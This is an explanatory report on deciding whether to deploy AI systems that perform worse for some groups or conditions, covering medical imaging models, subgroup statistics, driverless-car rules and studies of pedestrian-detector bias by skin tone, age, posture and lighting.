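# Deploying AI systems known to fail for some groups or in some conditions

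## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI system can work well on average but fail for a particular group of people or in particular conditions, such as snow or darkness. Developers often discover this during testing, and sometimes learn it from the people the system has failed. Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system (or keep it running), for whom, and with what safeguards. Much of the writing about that decision concerns driverless cars and medical AI.

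Suppose a team has built a model that flags chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, so that a doctor looks at them first. In the final test, a month before release, the model flags 900 of 1,000 adults with pneumonia but only 24 of 40 children with it. The gap is unintended and arose because nearly all of the training images came from adults. The hospitals waiting for the model treat both adults and children, and a month is too short to collect and label thousands of children's X-rays.

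The team has found a subgroup failure, meaning that the system performs materially worse for an identifiable set of people than for everyone else. The definition includes "materially" because almost any two groups will differ a little, and a small difference may be due to chance or may not affect anyone's care.

### Error rates, thresholds and baselines

The false negative rate is the share of real cases that a system misses. In the example, it is 10% for adults and 40% for children. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds, so it is 90% for adults and 60% for children. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags. If the test also included 400 children without pneumonia and the model flagged 40 of them, its false positive rate for children would be 10%. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive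 rate.

Calculating either error rate requires knowing which patients really had pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), when no such standard exists, a developer can report only how closely the new test agrees with some other method, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

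The same guidance treats every sensitivity figure as an estimate, since a different sample of patients would probably have produced a different number. With only 40 children, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 26% to 55% missed. Even the low end is far above the adults' 10%, so the team can be confident that the failure exists but much less confident of its size. Testing more children would narrow the range, but it would not remove the bias if they all came from one unrepresentative ward.

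Most such models give each X-ray a score, say from 0 to 100, and the team picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold for children from 50 to 30 might raise the number of sick children found from 24 to 32 and the number of healthy children flagged from 40 to 100. This would cut the error rate for sick children from 40% to 20% and raise the error rate for healthy children from 10% to 25%, without making the model any better at telling the two groups apart.

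The team can't determine from these numbers whether the model would harm children, because that depends on the baseline, meaning what a group would get without the system. If a hospital specialist reads every child's X-ray the same day and misses 15% of pneumonia cases, replacing the specialist with a model that misses 40% would make those children worse off. The same model would be an improvement in a clinic where a junior doctor working alone at night misses half.

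The obvious baseline for cars is a human driver, but which kind of driver is less clear. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. That is a stricter test than comparison with the drivers actually on the road, some of whom are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

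### What it means for a failure to be known

The team in the example has measured its failure, but developers often have less evidence. Google released DermAssist, a phone app for identifying skin conditions, in Europe in 2021. According to Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Google trained the underlying model on 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest skin type on the scale dermatologists commonly use. It validated the model on 4,146 more, of which one showed that skin type. Those few samples had to cover 26 skin conditions, so for many conditions the developers had no example on the darkest skin.

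We can suspect a problem there without a test result, but we need one to confirm it. Google said it gathered further data before the launch, and Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that the public information is too limited to show whether the app has helped or harmed dark-skinned people with melanoma.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* that a hospital should record a gap in the data like that one as uncertainty and add safeguards in proportion to the risk. When one group is tiny, finding no statistically significant difference between groups is not evidence of safety. They are equally wary of assuming that any difference found is real, since small samples and repeated testing can produce differences that would disappear in a larger study.

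Hospitals can also learn about a model's failures from complaints, such as when a nurse notices that the model keeps passing over toddlers or a patient reports being sent to the wrong clinic twice. Lee and colleagues want hospitals to record which version of the model was in use for each complaint, and to open a formal review after one severe event or a cluster of similar ones, even if no one has yet shown that the model was the cause.

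Knowing that a model performs worse for a group is also different from knowing that it has hurt anyone. Lee and colleagues distinguish a model-level disparity, a difference in error rates, from a patient safety signal, a disparity that could plausibly lead to preventable harm given how a hospital uses the model. Documented harm requires an actual consequence, such as a delayed diagnosis. The X-ray team's model has a disparity, and because doctors will use its flags to decide whom to see first, that disparity is also a safety signal. There is no documented harm, because no hospital has used the model yet.

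### Who decides

Before release, the decision belongs mainly to the developer, who chooses which groups to test, which patients the model is intended for, and whether to launch it. Once the model is on sale, each hospital decides whether and how to use it. Under the scheme that Lee and colleagues propose, a purchasing committee can buy the model with conditions, introduce it in stages, or decline it. After that, a clinical lead and a safety committee have the authority to pause it. The scheme still needs testing in practice, and it depends heavily on the information the seller provides. A hospital can act on a weakness in children only if the developer reports results for children separately or the hospital runs its own test.

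The EU's AI Act calls the developer a provider and the organisation using the system a deployer, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page use "operator" for providers, deployers, importers and distributors, which is broader than the everyday meaning of whoever runs the system from day to day.

Regulators vary in how much they decide. DermAssist went on sale in Europe under rules that let companies certify low-risk devices themselves, so in practice Google made the judgement; the app had no approval in the United States. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides much more about driverless cars. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). Those rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require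 the manufacturer to name the conditions in which its vehicles cannot drive themselves reliably, and the department decides whether to grant a permit. The department can later reduce the fleet, the area or the hours, require a person in the vehicle, or suspend or revoke the permit.

Even there, several parties share the decision. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the state, may tighten its own limits for certain times of day, road features or weather. An emergency official can also mark out an area, such as the scene of a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

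### People and conditions, users and bystanders

A context failure is materially worse performance in an identifiable set of conditions, rather than for a group of people as in a subgroup failure. The California DMV, for example, asks manufacturers about snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones. In medicine the condition might be an old scanner or a small rural clinic. A draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices treats both kinds of failure as AI bias, which it defines as a tendency to systematic error that can affect a subset of the intended population. It lists healthcare settings and input devices alongside sex and age.

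Failures for some groups should be distinguished from failures in some conditions. A car can wait for fog to lift, but moving a child to another hospital doesn't change the child's age group. Restricting a system by person also means sorting people, sometimes by legally protected characteristics. Vandersluis and Savulescu think the law in many countries may therefore favour releasing a system to everyone or to no one. Restricting a system by weather doesn't raise this problem.

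Failures for a group and failures in a condition are easy to confuse in the data. Lee and colleagues describe models for reading tissue slides that misdiagnose some demographic groups more often than others, and differences between hospitals, scanners and staining methods may account for part of the gap. If the cause is one make of scanner, a developer who collects more slides from the affected group will not have addressed it.

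In automated driving, the standard term "operational design domain" (ODD) means the stated set of roads, areas, times, speeds and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses the engineering society SAE's definition, which allows for limits on geography, time of day, environment and traffic. For example, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

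It also matters who suffers when the system fails. A passenger chose to get into the driverless car, but a cyclist beside it made no such choice and may not know that it has no driver. California's rules accordingly refer to both a vehicle's occupants and "other road users", and the new UN regulation defines the term "Other Road User". According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, experts working on the UN text reviewed a proposal to include animals in the definition.

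Who counts as a user is less clear in medicine, because the doctor operates the model but the result affects the patient. The draft FDA guidance counts both as users, along with caregivers and the administrators who help decide how to deploy a device. For the release decision, it is more useful to ask whether a group is excludable, meaning that someone can keep the system from affecting its members. A hospital, for example, can choose not to use the X-ray model on children. A car company cannot stop a child from stepping into the road, but it can keep its cars off that road when school ends. When a system fails for some bystanders, its deployer therefore often has to restrict where and when it operates.

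It isn't always possible to exclude patients either. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that a badly served group may be defined by a combination of traits that forms don't record and a receptionist couldn't spot.

### The available responses

A developer, buyer or regulator who knows of a failure can do any of the following:

- Delay the release, withholding the system from everyone until it works for all groups.
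- Release the system to everyone despite the failure. This is general release, which Vandersluis and Savulescu call expedited deployment.
- Adjust the model, by retraining it on more data from the affected group or by moving the threshold.
- Restrict it by person, for example by running the X-ray model on adults only.
- Restrict it by place or time, for example by keeping cars off snow-covered roads.
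- Hand cases to a person, known as deferral, when the model is unsure or the case is out of its range.
- Disclose the failure to buyers, to the people affected, or to the public.
- Withdraw a system already in use, for a while or for good.

Selective deployment means releasing a system only for the groups or conditions in which it works, such as patients of certain ages or certain kinds of weather. Mitigated deployment means releasing it to everyone, with extra safeguards for the group it serves poorly.

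Most of these responses can be combined. The X-ray team could release its model for adults, send children's X-rays straight to a radiologist, tell the hospitals why, and use the children's images to train the next version. Vandersluis and Savulescu similarly pair selective deployment with openness about the reasons, easier access to human diagnosis, and urgent collection of the missing data. In a mitigated release, the team might instead run the model on every child's X-ray, with a lower threshold and a compulsory second reading.

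Some combinations are nearly equivalent to a different option. If a radiologist reads every child's X-ray from scratch, the hospital has in effect excluded children from the model, even if the product is advertised for all ages. Google appears to have had a human specialist review questionable DermAssist images before users saw a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu see merit in that, but they liken extensive use of it for underrepresented groups to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine from 1770 that had a man hidden inside.

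## Measuring a subgroup failure and the harm it does

A team that sees a gap between groups in its test results first needs to know whether the gap is real or due to chance. If it is real, the team still has to work out whether the worse-served group would be better off without the system.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model that detects melanoma in photographs is tested on thousands of melanomas on light skin and misses 20% of them. The test set also contains 40 melanomas on dark skin, and the model misses 12 of them, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the dark-skin miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Because the interval includes 20%, the team can't tell whether the model is worse on dark skin or the 40 cases happened to be hard ones. It also can't rule out a miss rate more than twice the rate on light skin.

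If the model instead misses 120 of 400, the rate is still 30%, but the interval runs from about 26% to 35% and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases narrow it only to about a third of its former width. Only people with the disease count towards a miss rate, so if 1% of the people photographed have melanoma, the team needs about 40,000 dark-skinned patients to find 400 cases.

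These intervals come from the Wilson score formula. The simpler textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors) is unreliable in small samples. If a model finds all 20 of 20 cases, the textbook interval has no width, implying that the model never misses a case. The Wilson interval for the same result puts the true miss rate between 0 and 16%. Similar arithmetic determines how many failure-free cases a developer needs before lifting a restriction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared several methods on 80,000 simulated tests of language models, each with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which both did well at every test size.

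All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of images. A car's camera may record ten frames of the same pedestrian, and a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If 400 frames show 40 pedestrians ten times each, and the correlation between frames of the same person is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 73 independent frames. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even the standard correction for such clusters gave unreliable intervals, so they suggest modelling the clusters directly.

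### Testing many groups at once

A team that divides its patients by age, sex, skin tone and hospital soon has 20 groups to test. Suppose the model works equally well for all of them, the tests are independent, and the team uses the usual 5% significance level. The chance of no false alarms in 20 tests is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the team has a 64% chance of wrongly finding at least one failure. Real groups overlap, which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem.

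The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each group's result is tested at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for checking medical imaging models, uses the slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni correction. It tests the most extreme result at 0.25%, the next at 5% divided by 19, and so on until a result fails.

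Stricter tests also miss more real failures, especially in small groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) deal with this by separating the task of flagging groups for which a model seems to do badly from that of certifying groups for which it does well enough. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they hold certificates to a higher standard. All the bounds an auditor issues must be correct together with, say, 95% confidence, while for flags they limit the expected share that are false. They demonstrated the flagging method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by checking 58 combinations of race, sex and age while keeping the expected share of false flags to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also controls the share of false flags.

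That division makes sense for a release decision because a false certificate exposes patients or pedestrians to a failure that nobody is looking for, which is worse than the extra round of testing that a false flag requires.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the team counts every comparison it made. If someone scrolls through the results, notices that the model did badly on left-handed smokers and then tests only that group, they have in effect tested every group they looked at. Sutariya and Petersen warn against this practice. It is safer to list the groups in advance and check any surprising result on new data.

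### Combined groups and missing labels

Testing each characteristic separately can hide a failure completely. Suppose a model misses 30% of cases in young women and older men but 10% in young men and older women. If the four groups have the same number of cases, the model misses 20% of cases in women, men, the young and the old, so the failure appears only when the team looks at age and sex together.

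Combining characteristics quickly leaves few cases in each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so a test set with 1,000 cases of disease has about 17 for each on average. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small a group can be before a significance test becomes useless. Its main example compares how often a system gives people an unfavourable decision, rather than how often it makes mistakes. When 30% of the whole population gets an unfavourable decision, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must get one before the difference is statistically significant. When 90% of the population does, a group with fewer than 35 members can't show a significant disadvantage even if the system turns down every member.

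Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests to a manageable level by comparing each combined group with people who differ from it on every characteristic, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. But a gap between those two groups might be due to age alone or sex alone. Lee and colleagues would start with combinations where there is a plausible reason to expect failure, and would pool data from several hospitals when a single hospital has too few cases.

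Subgroup categories may be too coarse. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) measure skin tone on a continuous scale, using the lightness and yellowness of the pixels around a lesion. This lets them look for lower accuracy at rare tones, including rare tones within a single standard skin type.

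The hospital often hasn't recorded the characteristic. Some hospitals avoid collecting ethnicity because of privacy or discrimination law. Lee and colleagues caution that a guess from other data may not match how patients identify themselves. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model misses 40% of cases in one group and 10% in everyone else, and only 70 of the 100 patients the hospital assigns to the group belong to it. If the guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured miss rate for the group will be about 31%.

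A developer can also search for failing groups without group labels. One approach clusters similar test images, using the model's numerical summary of each image, and picks out the clusters with many errors. A person then looks for something the images in a cluster share, such as a type of scanner or a chest drain. This can turn up failures that nobody thought to test for. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, note that the patients a model fails may not fit the usual categories of sex, age or ethnicity. But a search for the worst clusters will always find some, if only by chance, so the team needs fresh cases to confirm them. Some clusters have no description that a doctor could act on.

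### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the melanoma model's true miss rate is 30% on dark skin and 20% on light skin. A test with 40 cases on dark skin will detect the difference only about 42% of the time, so it is more likely than not to find no significant difference. With 400 cases, the test will almost always detect it.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the claim that there is no difference, but never evidence for it. The alternative is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data exclude a difference that large. Under the journal's rule in *Time to restrict the use of p-values in Acta Orthopaedica*, authors may conclude that there is "no difference" only if the confidence interval excludes every difference that would matter to patients.

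The first melanoma test fails badly by that rule. Its interval runs from a miss rate 2 percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin to one 25 points higher. If the team had decided that a 5-point difference would matter, it couldn't claim the model was equally good for both groups.

### From a gap to evidence of harm

People can misread the cause of a real performance gap between groups. Accuracy, for instance, depends on how common the disease is. A model that finds 80% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people is about 95% accurate in a group where 1% are ill but only 92% accurate where 20% are ill, although its error rates among ill people and among healthy people are the same in both groups. Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer model and found significant gaps in accuracy between groups that seemed to come mainly from differences in how common the disease was.

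They also trained a chest X-ray model that wrongly labeled sick patients' X-rays as clear more often in some racial groups than in others. Yet they found no significant difference in how well the model ranked sick and healthy patients within each group. Using the same threshold for every group seemed to produce different mixtures of errors, which would be easier to fix than an inability to distinguish sick from healthy patients in some groups. But their test set contained only about 35 clear X-rays from each racial group, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in ranking.

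Lee and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: model-level disparity, patient safety signal and documented harm. Even a well-measured gap is only the lowest level. Whether it is also a safety signal depends on how the hospital uses the model. For example, a higher miss rate on dark skin matters less if a dermatologist examines everyone anyway. They don't think any single number can mark when a disparity becomes a safety signal. They want hospitals to set criteria beforehand that reflect how serious the possible harm is, which kind of error matters more, and how uncertain the estimates are.

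Lee and colleagues classify the published tests of dermatology models as evidence of disparity only. They treat research on an American algorithm that used past health spending to estimate medical need as stronger evidence. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because less had been spent on them at the same level of illness, which made them less likely to qualify for extra care. Such evidence usually becomes available after release, so a developer deciding whether to launch has to act on safety signals.

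Any claim of harm also depends on the baseline, which may differ from one group to the next.

### Worse than other groups, or worse than before

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. In each group 1% are ill, so there are 900 cases in A and 100 in B. Clinicians find 80% of the cases in A and 70% of those in B. A new model finds 90% in A but only 60% in B. We assume for now that it wrongly flags healthy people as often as the clinicians do. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the model found 75% of the cases in B instead.

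| Who reads the tests | Found in A | Found in B | Total found | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians for everyone | 720 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 790 | 10 points |
| Model for everyone | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 | 30 points |
| Model for A, clinicians for B | 810 (90%) | 70 (70%) | 880 | 20 points |
| Model for everyone, if it finds 75% in B | 810 (90%) | 75 (75%) | 885 | 15 points |

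Replacing the clinicians with the first model finds 90 more cases in A but 10 fewer in B. The total alone, a gain of 80, doesn't show B's loss. Using the model only on A keeps A's gain and avoids B's loss, so it finds the most cases of the three options.

If the model finds 75% of cases in B, the gap between the groups still widens, from 10 points under the clinicians to 15. A team that judged the model by the gap might withhold it from B, where the clinicians would then miss five more cases than the model would. Using the model on everyone is the best choice, because B also does better with it than under the clinicians.

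A team that cares only about the gap could also close it by making the first model worse for A. If the model found 60% of cases in both groups, 600 people would get a diagnosis, 190 fewer than with clinicians alone. Reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down. Goetz and colleagues discuss a real example of this choice, involving a breast cancer prognosis tool trained only on women. They report the argument that withholding the tool from women would be unethical, because giving it to them wouldn't worsen men's standard of care.

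That argument depends on the baseline staying the same. If a hospital cuts its specialist staff after buying a model for group A, the remaining clinicians may find fewer than 70% of the cases in group B. They could also find more, if the model frees them to spend more time on B.

It also depends on knowing the baseline. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, a set of questions for researchers, recommends comparing an algorithm's bias with the bias in the system already in use. A hospital therefore needs its clinicians' error rates for each group, measured against the same reference standard as the model's. Small samples make this comparison uncertain too. If the model finds 27 of 40 test cases from group B, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 52% to 80%. That range includes both 60%, at which group B should keep its clinicians, and 75%,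 at which it should get the model.

The gap between groups still matters when the worse-served group gains over its baseline. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues point out in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) that models tend to get worse as patients and practices change, and that the group that gained least may be the first to lose its gain. They favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over strict equality. In the example, a 75% detection rate is better than the clinicians' rate but might still fall below such a minimum.

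### Adding false alarms and severity

The example so far has assumed equal false alarms, which is rarely true in practice. Decision curve analysis, a standard method in medical statistics, puts missed cases and false alarms on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

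The first part is the share of people the test correctly flags, and the second is the share it wrongly flags, multiplied by a weight *w*. The weight comes from the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor and patient would want to act. If they would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer but not below, they are treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so *w* is 1/9.

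In a hypothetical study from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men have an aggressive prostate cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. For every 100 men, it finds 4 cancers and causes 9 unnecessary biopsies. If each unnecessary biopsy counts against the test by 1/9 as much as finding a cancer counts for it, the 9 biopsies offset one cancer found. The net benefit is then 3 per 100 men, the same as for a test that finds 3 cancers and causes no unnecessary biopsies.

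The same calculation can reverse the conclusion about group B. Suppose clinicians find 70 of the group's 100 cases and wrongly flag 5% of its 9,900 healthy members, or 495 people. The better version of the model finds 75 cases but wrongly flags 7%, or 693 people. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinicians score 70 − 5 = 65 and the model scores 75 − 7 = 68, so B should get the model. If a missed case is only nine times as bad, the clinicians score 15 and the model scores −2, which is worse than flagging nobody. The two scores are equal when a missed case is about 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

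The weight therefore has to reflect how serious the disease is and how much treatment helps. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cut that risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Weights can also differ between groups, since a biopsy is riskier for a frail 85-year-old than for a healthy 50-year-old.

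Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has averaged 30 minutes rather than 35, even if the difference could be due to chance. But a hospital, unlike the passenger, can often keep using clinicians for group B while it collects more cases. The confidence interval then helps it decide whether waiting is worthwhile, and Vickers and colleagues also accept this use.

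Net benefit works well for comparing two options within one group. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can mislead when used to compare groups with different rates of disease. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it leaves far more untreated illness where the disease is common. The paper's "subgroup net benefit" starts from the share of the group that is free of the disease and adds the model's net benefit, scaled by how well the treatment works. A group in which nobody has the disease scores 10,000 per 10,000 people.

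The study tested this on a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, using data on 477,558 people in the UK. With no one treated, white people scored 9,801 and Asian people 9,380. With a model that took ethnicity into account, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Leaving ethnicity out of the model reduced the Asian group's score by 32. Sending a random 5% of people for treatment also narrowed the gap, by 25, but did so by harming both groups with false alarms.

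Few developers have reported results in this form. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in the research on clinical prediction models and classed only one, subgroup net benefit, as a measure of clinical usefulness. The diabetes example measured gains against a policy of treating nobody. British doctors already use a risk score to identify people likely to develop diabetes, so the gains over current practice are probably smaller.

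## How well vehicles detect different pedestrians

Most published evidence on whether cars detect some pedestrians less reliably than others comes from tests of pedestrian detectors, the software that finds people in camera images. A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers compare these boxes with boxes drawn by hand, and usually count a person as detected if the overlap between the two boxes is at least half the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of people with no matching box.

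### Skin tone

In an early study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern compared detection of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in street photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They included only people who appeared large enough for an annotator to judge their skin tone, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set. They used average precision to score eight versions of two standard detectors. This measure combines how many people a detector finds with how many of the boxes it draws are right.

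Under the usual rule, which requires a detector's box to overlap the hand-drawn box by 50%, the detectors' average scores were 92.0% for people with lighter skin and 91.4% for people with darker skin. When the required overlap was 75%, the averages were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors were therefore finding darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned people, but placing the boxes around them less precisely.

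Wilson and colleagues warned that with 100 people, the score for darker skin could be off by 17 percentage points. They would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of 5 points. The gap appeared in all eight models, but all eight were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At night, the detector they tested did better on darker skin, though on only 15 people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the study for lower precision on darker skin in low light, which is the opposite of its night result.

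A larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. The detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of lighter-skinned ones, but nearly all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Their miss rates were 31 and 28 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians, while the average gap across the other six was about 0.2 points.

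The finding did not hold up in the revised version, which Li and colleagues published in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. There, the gap was 0.44 points in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. In the preprint, YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed exactly 38.78% of darker-skinned people, an odd coincidence for two different designs. In the revised results, neither misses more than about 5% at any level of image contrast. Their miss rates for adults also fell sharply between versions, so the original run of those two detectors may have contained an error.

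The revised result doesn't prove that detectors work equally well on all skin tones. It is based on 789 darker-skinned people, so for a detector that misses about 30% of pedestrians, the measured gap has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The skin-tone labels also came from Wilson and colleagues' dataset, so neither study covers people who were too small in the image to label.

### Children and low light

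The gap between children and adults did remain in the revised version. The detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults on average, a difference of 20.14 percentage points, compared with 19.67 in the preprint. All eight detectors did worse on children. The test included 591 children, enough to estimate each detector's miss rate for them to within about 4 percentage points.

The more accurate detectors did not reduce misses of children in the same proportion as misses of adults. In the revised results, Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, about five times the rate. PRNet, the worst, missed 44% of adults and 61% of children. A company that compared the two by overall miss rate would rightly prefer Faster R-CNN, but might not notice how much of the remaining risk fell on children.

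The detectors missed more pedestrians at night than by day. In the preprint, the average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day (about 20%), but at night they missed 40% of women and 37% of men. These averages include the two detectors whose results later changed, and the night images contained only about 70 children. But Faster R-CNN, which was not one of the two, showed the same pattern for age, and the revised version also reports wider gaps at night than by day.

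Rain probably did not reduce the detectors' age bias, although Li and colleagues suggest that it may have. They report that three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age bias in rain. But the average gap in miss rates between children and adults was 21.6 percentage points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images included only about 20 children, probably too few to detect the bias reliably.

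### Why some pedestrians are harder to detect

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians that detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. A child 1.1 metres tall standing 20 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. If size were the whole explanation, the gap would shrink as the car got closer. Li and colleagues compared the general spread of box sizes but did not compare children and adults who appeared equally tall, so other differences such as body proportions or behaviour could also contribute.

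Khoshkdahan and colleagues did control for size, though they were studying posture and obstruction rather than age. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They used the marked positions of each person's joints to work out whether the legs were together, whether an elbow was bent and which parts of the body were hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average, with these differences between groups:

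| Comparison | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 higher |
| Arms straight, compared with an elbow bent | 4.9 higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 higher |
| A leg or hip joint hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 higher |
| An arm or shoulder joint hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 higher |
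| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 higher |

They then repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, who are usually closer to the car. Every posture gap stayed in the same direction, and none changed by more than about 1.4 points on average. Hidden joints showed a similar pattern. Small size therefore can't explain these gaps. The side-view result matters most for safety because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side. The large effect of hidden legs is also worrying, since a parked car hides a person's legs.

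Low contrast is another likely cause, because a detector needs some visible difference between a person and the background, and dark clothing on an unlit street provides little. But poor light and partly hidden pedestrians don't explain the skin-tone gap that Wilson and colleagues measured. The gap was present in daytime images. When they removed partly hidden people from the test, the gap under the strict rule grew slightly.

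Scarce training examples can hurt a group in two ways. The detector has less to learn from, and because training usually counts every example equally, errors on a small group add little to the total error that training tries to reduce. Wilson and colleagues tested the second effect by counting each darker-skinned person three times as heavily. One detector's score under the strict rule rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin, so the gap shrank by only about a point. Children are rarer still in Li and colleagues' data, at 3% of the pedestrians with an age label.

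### Wheelchair users and reflective clothing

There is much less evidence about disabled pedestrians. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people using mobility aids outdoors, says that the main driving datasets label pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane. A developer who tests on those datasets can't calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. One older collection has more than 17,000 images of people with and without mobility aids, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that all were taken indoors, in places such as hospitals.

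Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested whether software could recognise different types of wheelchair in 467 images. The software did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones. Recognising the type of wheelchair would help a driverless taxi prepare for a passenger, but the results don't show whether the taxi would detect a wheelchair user crossing the road.

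Tests of reflective clothing have used whole cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three ordinary SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The cars had automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop the car if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, supported the work. The table shows how much each car slowed before impact when using low beams. A 100% reduction means the car avoided the mannequin.

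| Mannequin's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Slowed only with street lighting | 30% unlit, 84% in the brightest lighting | 100% |
| White | Slowed only with street lighting | About 34% | 100% |
| Reflective running jacket | 0% | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

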